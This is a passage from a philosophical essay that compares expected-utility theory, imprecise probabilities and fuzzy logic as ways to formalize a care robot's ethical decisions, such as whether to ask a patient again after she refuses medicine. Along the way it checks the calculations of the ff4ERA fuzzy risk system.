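The second set is slightly closer to the truth in every case, and the nurse can work this out before knowing what will happen. Mathematicians and philosophers later proved the general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out. For any set of degrees of belief that breaks the axioms, there is a set obeying them that is more accurate whatever happens. No such alternative exists for a set that already obeys the axioms.

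The result requires a measure of accuracy that is continuous and "strictly proper", meaning that anyone with probabilistic beliefs expects her own to score better than any others. A penalty based on the square of a belief's distance from the truth qualifies, but one based on the distance itself does not. Under the second penalty, someone who believed a statement to degree 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by staying at 0.7 and only 0.3 by moving to 1, so she would expect to do better by exaggerating. Strict propriety is therefore a reasonable requirement, but the philosopher Ben Levinstein has found a case where it fails. The importance of being right about something can depend on what happens. Accuracy about the side effects of a hospital drug, for instance, matters much more if the patient ends up in hospital. If the weights vary in this way, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the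 argument no longer works.

Joyce also assumed that every statement is simply true or false. J. Robert Williams removed that assumption in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) and found that rational degrees of belief should be weighted averages of the possible truth values. If the only truth values are 1 and 0, these averages are ordinary probabilities. If "the patient's condition is severe" can be true to degree 0.6, a fully informed nurse should believe it to degree 0.6, and her degrees of belief need not follow the standard probability axioms.

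The case for probability is therefore strong for statements with sharp boundaries, whether one cares about bets, consistency or truth. But the betting and accuracy arguments leave open which probabilities to have. A nurse might believe to degree 0.99 that a vitamin tablet prevents heart attacks, and to degree 0.01 that it does not. No bookmaker could use these beliefs to sell her a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but she is badly wrong about the tablet and needs medical evidence to correct her.

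### From probability to expected harm

Expected harm is the size of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. If a mild relapse has harm 10 and a hospital admission harm 100, leaving the patient alone has expected harm 0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7. If asking again halves both risks but puts pressure on her that counts as harm 2, its expected harm is 3.5 + 2 = 5.5, so the robot should ask again. If the pressure counted as 4, the total would be 7.5 and the robot should leave her alone.

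A hospital that faces thousands of similar refusals has a simple reason to use this sum, because the average harm per case will tend towards it. That reason is weaker for one patient deciding once, because she will have either a relapse or a healthy week, not an average of the two. In either case, someone has to explain where the 10, the 100 and the 2 come from.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

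The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both points in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, with a proof that first appeared in its 1947 edition. They began with a person's preferences between gambles, where a gamble assigns probabilities to outcomes and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. In a common modern statement, the preferences must satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same for gambles as for any other options. The other two concern mixtures of gambles:

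- Continuity: if gamble L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, then a chance p of L with N otherwise is at least as good as the same chance p of M with N otherwise, and the converse also holds, whatever N is and for every p above 0.

If the preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. This holds even if the person does no arithmetic and expects to face the gamble only once. Harm is the drop in utility from some starting point, so minimizing expected harm and maximizing expected utility give the same ranking.

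Lorkowski and Kreinovich describe a way to measure utilities in *Likert-Scale Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*. The scale runs between a very bad outcome and a very good one, for example death with utility 0 and full health with utility 1. To place a mouth ulcer that heals in a week on this scale, a patient chooses between having the ulcer for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9995, the ulcer has utility 0.9995. The first question sets p at 0.5, and each answer halves the range in which the utility can lie. Ten answers narrow that range to about 0.001, and twenty to less than a millionth.

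A complicated gamble then reduces to a simple one. Independence lets us replace each of its outcomes with the gamble between full health and death that she finds equally good. This leaves a single overall chance of full health, equal to the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. She prefers a higher chance of full health, so she ranks gambles by that sum.

The utilities are unique only up to a positive linear change. Multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change any comparison between gambles, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is hotter. "Death has harm 1,000" therefore means nothing by itself. A ratio of differences, such as "the drop from health to death is 2,000 times the drop from health to an ulcer", is meaningful because it stays the same when the scale changes. The axioms also do not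 connect one person's scale with another's, so adding the patient's harm to her nurse's requires a further judgment about how the two scales compare.

### A small chance of death against a certain injury

Suppose that refusing the medicine carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, while taking it removes that risk but is certain to cause the mouth ulcer. We ignore the harm of pressing the patient for now. Let the harm of the ulcer be 1 and the harm of death be D. Refusing then has an expected harm of D/1,000, and taking the medicine has an expected harm of 1. Refusing is therefore worse exactly when D is greater than 1,000.

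| Death counts as | Expected harm of refusing | Expected harm of taking it | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ulcers | 0.5 | 1 | Refusing |
| 1,000 ulcers | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 2,000 ulcers | 2 | 1 | Taking it |
| 1,000,000 ulcers | 1,000 | 1 | Taking it |

The probability is the same in every row. Better medical evidence might change it to 1 in 10,000, but the verdict would then depend on whether death counts as more harm than 10,000 ulcers, which no study of relapse rates could determine.

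The von Neumann–Morgenstern method cannot answer the question independently either. It may involve asking the patient whether she prefers having an ulcer for certain to a gamble with a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, which is the original question about the medicine. The theorem takes a preference ordering over gambles as given. Somebody who thought death only twice as bad as an ulcer could satisfy all four axioms.

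The theorem adds a way to extend the ordering to new cases. If the patient has said that death is as bad as 2,000 ulcers, and she accepts the axioms, she is committed to accepting the ulcer to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death but not to avoid a 1 in 5,000 risk. A defender can also point out that disagreements become much easier to locate. Two nurses who argue about the medicine can find out whether they differ about D or about the chance of death, and evidence could settle only the latter.

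Some people say that no number of ulcers is as bad as a death. They reject continuity, because they would accept an ulcer to avoid even the smallest chance of death. They then face the difficulty, described in the previous section, about driving to the pharmacy for headache pills.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

A simple sum of harms does not depend on who bears them. Suppose one plan gives the patient a 1 in 1,000 chance of death that she has knowingly accepted, and another gives the same chance to her neighbour, who knows nothing about it. If the two deaths would be equally bad, the plans have the same expected harm. Most people would say that the second plan wrongs the neighbour even if he comes to no harm.

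The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Dies from a chosen risk" and "dies from an imposed risk" are different outcomes, and so are "survives" and "survives an imposed risk". The axioms allow a person to give them different utilities. A person can treat fairness in the same way. In a case of the kind the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967, two patients equally need a single dose. If giving it to the first is as good as giving it to the second, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first. Many people think the toss is fairer. A defender of the axioms can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over.

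The reply works, but if a person may redescribe outcomes however she likes, she can make almost any set of choices fit the axioms. The stamp collector who pays to trade in a circle could say that stamp A received in exchange for B differs from stamp A received in exchange for C. The axioms constrain choices only once somebody has decided which differences count, and that decision is ethical. The reply therefore keeps the arithmetic fixed by letting the designer choose what goes into it, and consent is the hardest case for that choice.

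### When nobody knows the probabilities

For a new drug, or a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, there may be no good reason to put the risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000. In such cases, many philosophers and statisticians represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probabilities, one for each way of making her opinion precise. A nurse can then say that the risk of death from refusing is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500.

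Suppose she agrees that death is as bad as 1,000 ulcers. Refusing the medicine then has an expected harm of between 0.2 and 2 ulcers, compared with 1 for taking it. Refusing is better at some probabilities in her range and worse at others, so the calculation doesn't settle which she should choose. If the range had been from 1 in 900 to 1 in 100, taking the medicine would have been better at every probability in it, and she wouldn't have needed a more precise estimate.

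She could adopt a further rule for the undecided cases. A cautious rule picks the option with the lowest maximum expected harm. Here that is taking the medicine, which has a maximum of 1, compared with 2 for refusing. But caution is an ethical choice, and the rule gives the same answer even if most of the range favours refusing. A permissive rule allows any option that at least one probability in the range favours, so she could either take the medicine or refuse it.

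The permissive rule also has a problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010. Suppose a person's probabilities for some statement run from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet loses $10 if the statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. The rule lets her refuse the first bet, because at 0.8 it has an expected loss of $5, and the second, because at 0.1 it has an expected loss of $7.50. Yet taking both would have earned her $5 for certain. With a single probability, she could not have had good reason to refuse both, because refusing the first requires a probability of at least 0.6 and refusing the second requires one of at most 0.4.

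Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. One can reply that the person offered the two bets should consider them together as one plan, as the hospital had to do with the ten missed doses. This resolves the example if she knows that the second bet is coming. A precise number chosen only to avoid indecision would also make her opinion look better supported than it is, so a set of probabilities seems a more honest report of what she knows.

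### Rejecting independence or completeness

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom with two pairs of gambles. The statistician Leonard Savage later presented them as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes here are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
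| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Someone might prefer A to B because A makes her rich for certain, and D to C because she will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and so do C and D. On those tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. If independence holds, what the other 89 tickets pay cannot matter, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. She prefers D to C, so no assignment of utilities fits both her choices.

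Savage admitted that he at first made the same choices, but after setting out the tickets he decided that his preference for D was a mistake and changed it. Others keep both preferences after seeing the table, and how often this happens is an empirical question. A defender of the axiom can again redescribe an outcome, because winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings a regret that winning nothing in gamble D does not.

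In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences without redescribing anything. On her theory, a person may care about how the possible outcomes are spread as well as their average. A gamble's score is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability p of getting at least that much, such as p², instead of by p itself. If 0, 1 and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, then A is better than B, because A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.99. D is better than C, because C scores 0.11² ≈ 0.012 and D scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. A nurse who used such a function could give a small chance of death more weight than its expected harm, without claiming that death is any worse.

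The problem arises when choices come in sequence. Suppose this person plans to take A over B, then learns that her ticket is among the first eleven. She must now choose between a certain million, which scores 1, and a 10 in 11 chance of five million, which scores about 1.65. She switches to the gamble, even though her plan only mattered if her ticket was in that group. She can keep to the plan by resolving in advance not to reconsider, but defenders of independence think a rational person should not need to.

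Completeness is easier to give up. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, doubted it in 1962. He kept versions of the other axioms and proved that there is still a utility scale on which every gamble the person strictly prefers has the higher expected utility. But a gamble's higher expected utility no longer shows that she prefers it, because she may not rank the two gambles at all. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered her exact ordering with a set of utility scales. She ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every scale in the set.

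Suppose the patient won't say exactly how much worse death is than an ulcer, but is sure that it is at least as bad as 200 ulcers and at most as bad as 50,000. If refusing the medicine carries a 1 in 100 chance of death, its expected harm is between 2 and 500 ulcers, so taking the medicine is better for every value in her range. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is between 0.002 and 0.5 ulcers, so refusing is better for every value. At 1 in 1,000, it is between 0.2 and 50 ulcers, so the two options remain unranked, and the robot still has to decide whether to ask her again.

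## The case for fuzzy logic

The arguments for probability work best for statements with sharp boundaries, but moral assessments contain many words without them, such as "severe", "risky" and "competent". Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, pointed out that many everyday classes, such as tall men, have no precise conditions for membership. He proposed that things can belong to such classes to a degree.

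Dyoub and Lisi apply this to ethics. They write that morality is "a fuzzy concept because it lacks clear boundaries" and that it varies with context, culture and individual perspective. In an earlier paper, *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, they say that nobody can estimate an ethical risk precisely without completely understanding the system involved. Gaps in that understanding leave "fuzziness", which they say includes imprecision, vagueness and incompleteness.

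The lack of sharp boundaries in ethical concepts supports using degrees of truth, but incomplete information and variation between cultures do not. Incomplete information causes uncertainty that a blood test, for example, might remove. Variation between cultures is a form of disagreement, and two nurses can disagree about a case that each finds clear.

### Similar patients, similar treatment

The best argument for degrees of truth starts from a definition of vagueness that the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008). On this definition, a word is vague if, whenever two things are very close in the respects that matter to the word, applying it to one is very close in truth to applying it to the other. For example, a hospital stay of 72 hours and a stay one minute shorter are very close in every respect that matters to "severe". If the only truth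 values are 1 and 0, then somewhere on the scale "severe" must have the value 1 for one stay and 0 for a stay a minute shorter. With degrees of truth, the value can fall gradually as stays get shorter.

This can matter when the robot has to choose how long to wait before asking the patient again. Suppose a nurse has told it to wait 10 minutes if the patient's fever is high and 120 minutes if it is not. As before, "high fever" is true to degree 0 at 37.5 °C and to degree 1 at 39.5 °C. One common method averages the two waiting times, weighting each by how far its rule applies.

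| Temperature | Degree of "high fever" | Wait using degrees | Wait using a threshold at 38.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 °C | 0 | 120 min | 120 min |
| 38.4 °C | 0.45 | 70.5 min | 120 min |
| 38.5 °C | 0.5 | 65 min | 10 min |
| 39.5 °C | 1 | 10 min | 10 min |

When the temperature reading rises from 38.4 to 38.5 °C, the wait falls by five and a half minutes using degrees of membership and by nearly two hours using the threshold. A home thermometer can easily be wrong by that 0.1 °C.

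This is just a straight-line formula, and it works whether or not anyone calls the numbers degrees of truth, but without fuzzy rules somebody would have had to write it. With them, the nurse describes the clear cases in her own words and the arithmetic fills in the rest. This convenience helps explain why engineers use fuzzy logic in washing machines, cameras and chemical plants. Dyoub and Lisi mention these applications, along with a water-pollution index that combines chemical concentrations, acidity and temperature. But an engineer can check whether a washing machine got the clothes clean, while no instrument measures whether the robot waited for the right length of time.

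The benefit is also smaller if the robot has only a few actions to choose from. In Dyoub and Lisi's 2025 version of the dilemma, the robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again now if it is high. Somewhere on the scale, a tiny change in the patient's condition must still change what the robot does.

Degrees also help with the sorites paradox, in which the premise "if a stay of some length is a severe harm, so is a stay one minute shorter" leads from a 30-day stay to a one-minute stay. Suppose "severe" is true to degree 0 for a stay of one day, to degree 1 for a stay of seven days, and in proportion in between. Those six days contain 8,640 minutes, so "severe" loses 1/8,640 of its truth with each minute. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "if A then B" is completely true when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise has the degree

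1 − (degree of A − degree of B).

Each instance of the premise is therefore true to at least degree 0.9998. An argument with thousands of almost true premises can lose a little truth at each step, and this one has lost all of it by the time the stay is down to one day. This explains why no single step looks wrong even though the conclusion is absurd.

The explanation depends on Łukasiewicz's rule for "if". Another standard rule gives "if A then B" the degree of truth of "not A" or of B, whichever is higher. Under that rule, an instance from the middle of the range is only about half true, so it is hard to see why anybody accepted it.

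### Possibility and probability

In 1978 Zadeh built a second theory on fuzzy sets. Possibility theory measures uncertainty, as probability does, but combines its numbers differently. A possibility distribution gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how far the available information leaves room for it, and at least one outcome must have possibility 1. A statement is as possible as the most possible outcome that would make it true, so

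Poss(A or B) = max(Poss(A), Poss(B)).

Zadeh illustrated the difference between possibility and probability with the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Hans could eat three as easily as two, so both numbers have a possibility of 1. But he usually eats two, so two has a probability of 0.8 and three has a probability of 0.1. An outcome can therefore be entirely possible but improbable, although any impossible outcome is also improbable.

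The theory also gives each statement a necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. Suppose a nurse gives "no relapse" possibility 1, "mild relapse" 0.7 and "hospital" 0.2. Then "some relapse" has possibility 0.7, the larger of the two relapse values, because possibilities are not added as probabilities are. Its necessity is 0, because "no relapse" is fully possible. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who developed the theory further, showed that possibility and necessity can serve as upper and lower limits on a probability. Here the probability of a relapse lies between 0 and 0.7, a range that includes the 0.25 from the earlier examples. A nurse who knows nothing can give every outcome possibility 1 instead of inventing a probability. Possibility theory is therefore related to the sets of probabilities in the previous section, but simpler.

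Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that ethical rules call for possibility instead of probability. One of their reasons is that some moral properties, such as never contradicting oneself in one's conduct, are possible but rare. Another comes from a care robot that a user asks to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed, and should leave them closed if she is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. She rates how far each kind of clothing makes her dressed:

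| Clothing | Value |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Skirt, trousers or other bottoms | 0.5 |
| Shirt or other top | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat, belt or tie | 0.1 |
| Jewellery or other accessories | 0 |

A woman counts as dressed if her clothes have a value of at least 0.8. She is more likely to wear socks than a sundress in winter, but the cold does not change the value of socks, and only the sundress makes her dressed. A second pair of socks does not make her any more dressed, so Assadi and Inverardi take the maximum of the values instead of adding them.

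They are right about the socks, but they compare answers to two different questions. "How likely is she to wear socks?" and "How dressed is somebody in socks?" differ in the same way as the labels on Bezdek's two bottles, and a defender of probability would not use the answer to one to answer the other. The values are degrees of membership in "dressed". They don't measure possibility in the sense just described, because if the robot can see what she is wearing, it has no uncertainty about her clothes.

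The maximum also gives the wrong result for ordinary clothes, since a user in a shirt and trousers would be dressed only to degree 0.5. Assadi and Inverardi therefore take the maximum within each type of garment and add the results across types, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. (Their algorithm adds only distinct values, so if she had rated tops and bottoms at 0.45 each, it would count only one of them and treat her as undressed.) Łukasiewicz's logic has two rules for "or", taking the maximum and adding degrees up to a limit of 1, so a single fixed logic can supply both. But a person has to decide to use the maximum for a second pair of socks and the sum for a pair of trousers.

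A designer can also use fuzzy logic and probability together. In 1968 Zadeh defined the probability of a vague event as the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the degree to which the word applies to it. Suppose the patient has a 0.03 chance of a hospital stay of two and a half days and a 0.02 chance of a stay of five and a half. On the scale used for the sorites paradox, these stays are severe to degrees 0.25 and 0.75, so the probability of a severe stay is

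0.03 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.0225.

This has the same form as expected harm, with the degree of severity in place of the size of the harm. But the two are not interchangeable, because a degree cannot go above 1. A seven-day stay and a 70-day stay are both severe to degree 1, although it would be odd to call them equally harmful.

### A harm score, step by step

*ff4ERA* (Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi, 2025) applies a full fuzzy system to the patient who refuses her medicine. The system gives each of three risks a magnitude from 0 to 100. In the paper's example, these are 78 for physical harm, 25 for violating her autonomy and 65 for loss of trust. The system calculates the magnitude for physical harm from four inputs, each rated from 1 to 10: 8 for the severity of her illness, 6 for her mental state, 7 for blood pressure and 9 for body temperature. It then uses certainty factors and expert weights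 to turn the three magnitudes into a ranking.

The first step turns each rating into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", using triangular membership functions. A triangle (a, b, c) is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, and falls back to 0 at c. For severity and mental state, "low" is (1, 1, 5), "medium" is (3, 5, 7) and "high" is (5, 10, 10). For blood pressure and temperature, "low" ends at 4 and "high" starts at 6. A severity of 8 is "high" to degree (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6.

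| Input | Low | Medium | High | Where *ff4ERA* has a different degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Medium 0.15 |
| Mental state 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | High 0.05 |
| Blood pressure 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Medium 1 |
| Temperature 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | – |

The last column lists degrees that do not follow from the functions. The clearest case is blood pressure, which Dyoub and colleagues list as fully medium at 7, where their triangular function for "medium" returns to 0.

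The system then applies three rules, taking the smaller degree for "and" and the larger for "or":

- If severity, blood pressure or temperature is high, physical harm is high. This rule applies to degree max(0.6, 0.25, 0.75) = 0.75.
- If severity is medium and mental state is medium, physical harm is medium. This applies to degree min(0, 0.5) = 0.
- If severity is low and mental state is high, physical harm is low. This applies to degree min(0, 0.2) = 0.

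The words "low", "medium" and "high" also have triangles on the output scale from 0 to 100: (0, 0, 50), (25, 50, 75) and (50, 100, 100). The system cuts off the top of each triangle at the degree to which its rule applies, then overlays the pieces and keeps the highest edge. Here only "high" contributes, and its edge rises from 0 at a score of 50 to 0.75 at 87.5, then stays flat up to 100.

Defuzzification turns this shape into one number. Dyoub and colleagues use the centroid, the point on the scale at which the shape would balance if someone cut it out of cardboard. The sloping part has an area of ½ × 37.5 × 0.75 = 14.0625 and balances at 75. The flat part has an area of 12.5 × 0.75 = 9.375 and balances at 93.75. The score is therefore

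(14.0625 × 75 + 9.375 × 93.75) / 23.4375 = 82.5,

compared with the 78 in their July 2025 paper. Their own list of degrees does not give 78 either. With severity medium to degree 0.15, the "medium" rule applies to degree 0.15, and the centroid is 76.3. The same calculation gives 19.4 for autonomy, compared with their 25, and 59.8 for trust, compared with their 65, if "unclear" and "calm" mean low ratings and "frustrated" and "long" mean high ones.

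The errors matter little in this example because the three risks stay in the same order. An outsider can find them because every function and rule is open to inspection, which is a point in favour of the method. Inspection also shows that none of the three rules applies to any degree for a patient with severity 2, mental state 2, blood pressure 5 and temperature 5, so the centroid is 0 divided by 0. Dyoub and Lisi's simpler system uses only severity and mental state, and has a rule for each of the nine combinations. Their *fEDM+* (2026) extends that system with explanations at the level of ethical principles.

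The centroid is also only one way to get a single number. The bisector, which divides the shape into two equal areas, gives a score of 84.2, and the mean of maximum, which averages the points where the shape is highest, gives 93.75. Dyoub and colleagues mention both methods but choose the centroid because it is the most widely used.

### When a sicker patient scores lower

Dyoub and colleagues set five criteria for a sound system. One is monotonicity, which requires a small increase in any input to produce an increase in the risk score. To test it, they varied the severity of the patient's illness from 1 to 10 and held her other three ratings fixed. The harm score fell at first and then rose. Their functions give these values, if a rating of 1 counts as fully low:

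| Severity | "High" rule | "Medium" rule | "Low" rule | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

(For this test they list a slightly different function for temperature, which moves the scores at 1, 4 and 8 by less than half a point.)

Almost the whole rise in the score from 61.6 to 83.3 happens before severity has any effect on the "high" rule. The patient's temperature keeps that rule at 0.75 until severity passes 8.75, so until then the score changes only because the other two rules add different amounts. At severity 4, the "medium" rule adds a block of area centred on 50, which lowers the balance point. By severity 7, the "medium" and "low" rules have both stopped applying, and the score rises because they no longer lower it. The table therefore does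 not support their explanation that the "medium" rule dominates in the middle of the range and the "high" rule takes over above 7.

Dyoub and colleagues call the dip an expected result of overlapping functions and suggest narrowing "medium", moving "high" to the left or making the "medium" rule less certain. Moving "high" would not remove the dip. Even if the "high" rule applied to degree 1 at severity 4, the score would be 62.8, still below the 65.9 at severity 1. Using the mean of maximum would remove the dip, but the score would then be 93.75 at severities 1, 4 and 8. Their abstract describes the system's behaviour as "mostly monotonic", but their conclusion lists monotonicity among the criteria the system satisfies.

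A designer can write rules that never lower the score of a sicker patient, so the dip does not refute fuzzy logic. But each of the three rules sounds sensible by itself, so a nurse who approved them one at a time would find the dip only by testing the whole system.

### "Severe and not severe"

The main logical objection is to the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and it applies even if the membership functions are perfect. If "her condition is severe" is true to degree 0.5, then "her condition is not severe" is also true to degree 0.5. "Severe and severe" should have degree 0.5 because it only repeats the claim, while "severe and not severe" should have degree 0 because it is a contradiction. But the inputs to "and" are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so a rule that uses only the degrees must give both the same output.

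| Statement | Min | Multiplication | Łukasiewicz's rule | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and severe | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Severe and not severe | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Kit Fine gave a version of this argument in 1975, in the paper that set out supervaluationism. He imagined a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the colours exclude each other. The degrees of truth of the two simpler sentences don't capture such connections between them.

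The same thing can happen on a hospital ward. Suppose Anna's condition is severe to degree 0.6 and Beth's to degree 0.5, and the robot has a rule to visit Beth first if Beth's condition is severe and Anna's is not. If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees, the rule applies to degree min(0.5, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4, although Anna is sicker and no acceptable boundary for "severe" could include Beth and leave out Anna.

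Dorothy Edgington, another philosopher, argued against min using the example of balls that vary in colour and size. Two balls are both small to degree 0.5, but one is red to degree 1 and the other to degree 0.5. The first is clearly the better example of a small red ball, yet min makes both "red and small" to degree 0.5. Multiplication does better, giving 0.5 and 0.25, but it makes "severe and severe" less true than "severe".

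Edgington kept the idea of degrees. In 1997 she proposed degrees of truth, called verities, that combine as probabilities do. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A times the verity B would have if A counted as definitely true. Suppose "severe" has verity 0.5. If it counted as definitely true, "severe" would have verity 1 and "not severe" would have verity 0, so "severe and severe" has verity 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and "severe and not severe" has verity 0.5 × 0 = 0. This method gives the expected answer in every example above. Its drawback is that the verities of the parts don't determine the verity of the compound, so a designer has to specify how severity, temperature and the rest depend on one another. A system like *ff4ERA* could no longer use its simple arithmetic.

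### Elkan's theorem

In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993), the computer scientist Charles Elkan assumed the best-known fuzzy rules (min, max and 1 − x) and that statements equivalent in classical logic have the same degree of truth. He proved from these assumptions that, for any two statements A and B, B's degree of truth is either the same as A's or 1 minus A's.

The result can be shown with two statements that are always true in classical logic, "she is severely ill or she is not" and "the case is urgent or it is not". They are classically equivalent, so they must have the same degree of truth. If "severely ill" has degree 0.7, "severely ill or not" has degree max(0.7, 0.3) = 0.7. "Urgent or not urgent" must then also have degree 0.7, so "urgent" must have degree 0.7 or 0.3. By the same reasoning, if any statement is completely true, every other statement must have degree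 1 or 0, and fuzzy logic reduces to Boolean logic.

Fuzzy logicians reply that they never accepted the further condition. They have always held that "severe or not severe" is less than completely true in a borderline case, so they have no reason to treat all classically equivalent statements alike. This reply succeeds against the theorem. Many classical equivalences still hold in fuzzy logic, including the one between A and "not not A".

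But giving up the rest creates a practical problem, as the single equivalence that Elkan used in a later version of the proof shows. In classical logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B". Let A be "her condition is severe", with degree 0.2, and B be "somebody is watching her closely", with degree 0.4. "It is not the case that her condition is severe and nobody is watching her closely" then has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8. The other wording has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. Two managers who drafted the same hospital policy in these two ways would get different scores from the robot, and a lawyer could not tell them which translation was right.

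Elkan also asked why fuzzy controllers work so well in spite of this. He answered that they usually have few rules, seldom use the conclusion of one rule as the input to another, and contain numbers that engineers adjust until the machine performs well. The harm score in *ff4ERA* has three rules, and none uses another's conclusion, but Dyoub and colleagues did not adjust its numbers to fit the outcomes of real patients.

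### Defending the arithmetic

One defence is to change the operations. With Łukasiewicz's rules, "severe and not severe" always has degree 0, and "severe or not severe", which adds the two degrees, always has degree 1. The robot's rule about Beth and Anna then applies to degree 0, as it should. However, "severe and severe" also has degree 0 when "severe" is half true. A defender can use min for that statement, because Łukasiewicz's logic contains min as a second kind of "and". But the same degrees go into both statements, so the person translating the English into symbols has to choose between the two kinds by understanding what the statements mean.

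Nicholas J. J. Smith keeps min, max and 1 − x but changes the definition of a valid argument. He counts an argument as valid if its conclusion can never be less than half true when all its premises are more than half true. He shows that exactly the classically valid arguments pass this test, so a reasoner can accept degrees of truth and still reason by classical rules. "Severe and not severe" can be half true but never more, so it is never true enough to rely on as a premise. "Beth's condition is severe and Anna's is not" is likewise never more than half true while Anna is the sicker patient.

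This is the most convincing reply for human reasoning, at least for someone who accepts that a borderline contradiction is half true instead of false. It helps a fuzzy rule system less. In *ff4ERA*, a rule that applies to a degree below one half, such as 0.4, still adds its area to the output shape and shifts the centroid, so the statement about Beth and Anna would still affect the robot.

### Too much precision

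Degrees also bring back some of the sharp boundaries they were meant to avoid. If "high fever" reaches degree 1 at 39.5 °C, then a fever is completely high at 39.5 °C and not quite completely high at 39.49 °C, though nobody who uses the word "high" draws a boundary there. Justifying a degree of 0.5 rather than 0.52 for 38.5 °C is just as hard.

Smith answers that many membership functions fit people's use of a vague word equally well, and that nothing makes one of them correct. A nurse could then say that her patient's condition is severe to a degree between 0.4 and 0.6, much as the nurse in the previous section gave a range of probabilities. Smith seems right about vague words, but a robot can act on a range only if every degree within it leads to the same action. Otherwise, its designer has to pick a function.

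The choice of limits can be wrong in ways that no logic detects. To measure distress in a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi count a heart rate from 90 to 153 beats a minute as medium and only a rate above 180 as fully high. Their medium range matches the usual target range for a 40-year-old who is exercising. A heart rate of 150 in a patient lying in bed ought to worry a nurse, but it would count as medium.

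Their robot then averages three levels of distress (0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high), weighting each by how far its rules apply. In their example the result is 0.635. They count anything above 0.6 as high distress, so the robot would open the curtains even if the user were undressed. But if only the rules for medium and high distress apply, medium has 55 per cent of the weight in that result and high has 45 per cent. If the limit were 0.65, halfway between the two levels, the curtains would stay closed.

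## The case that no fixed logic will do

In the curtain example, moving one limit from 0.6 to 0.65 reverses what the robot does. A defender of fuzzy logic would look for a better limit, just as a defender of expected harm would look for better utilities. Some moral philosophers think this search cannot succeed, because good moral judgment does not follow any set of rules that could be written down in advance.

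### McDowell on uncodifiability

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. He finds it "quite implausible" that her moral outlook, or any reasonably adult one, would fit into general principles from which she could deduce what to do once she had the facts. However subtle a code of such principles is, he thinks cases will inevitably arise in which applying it mechanically strikes its author as wrong, even though she has not changed her mind.

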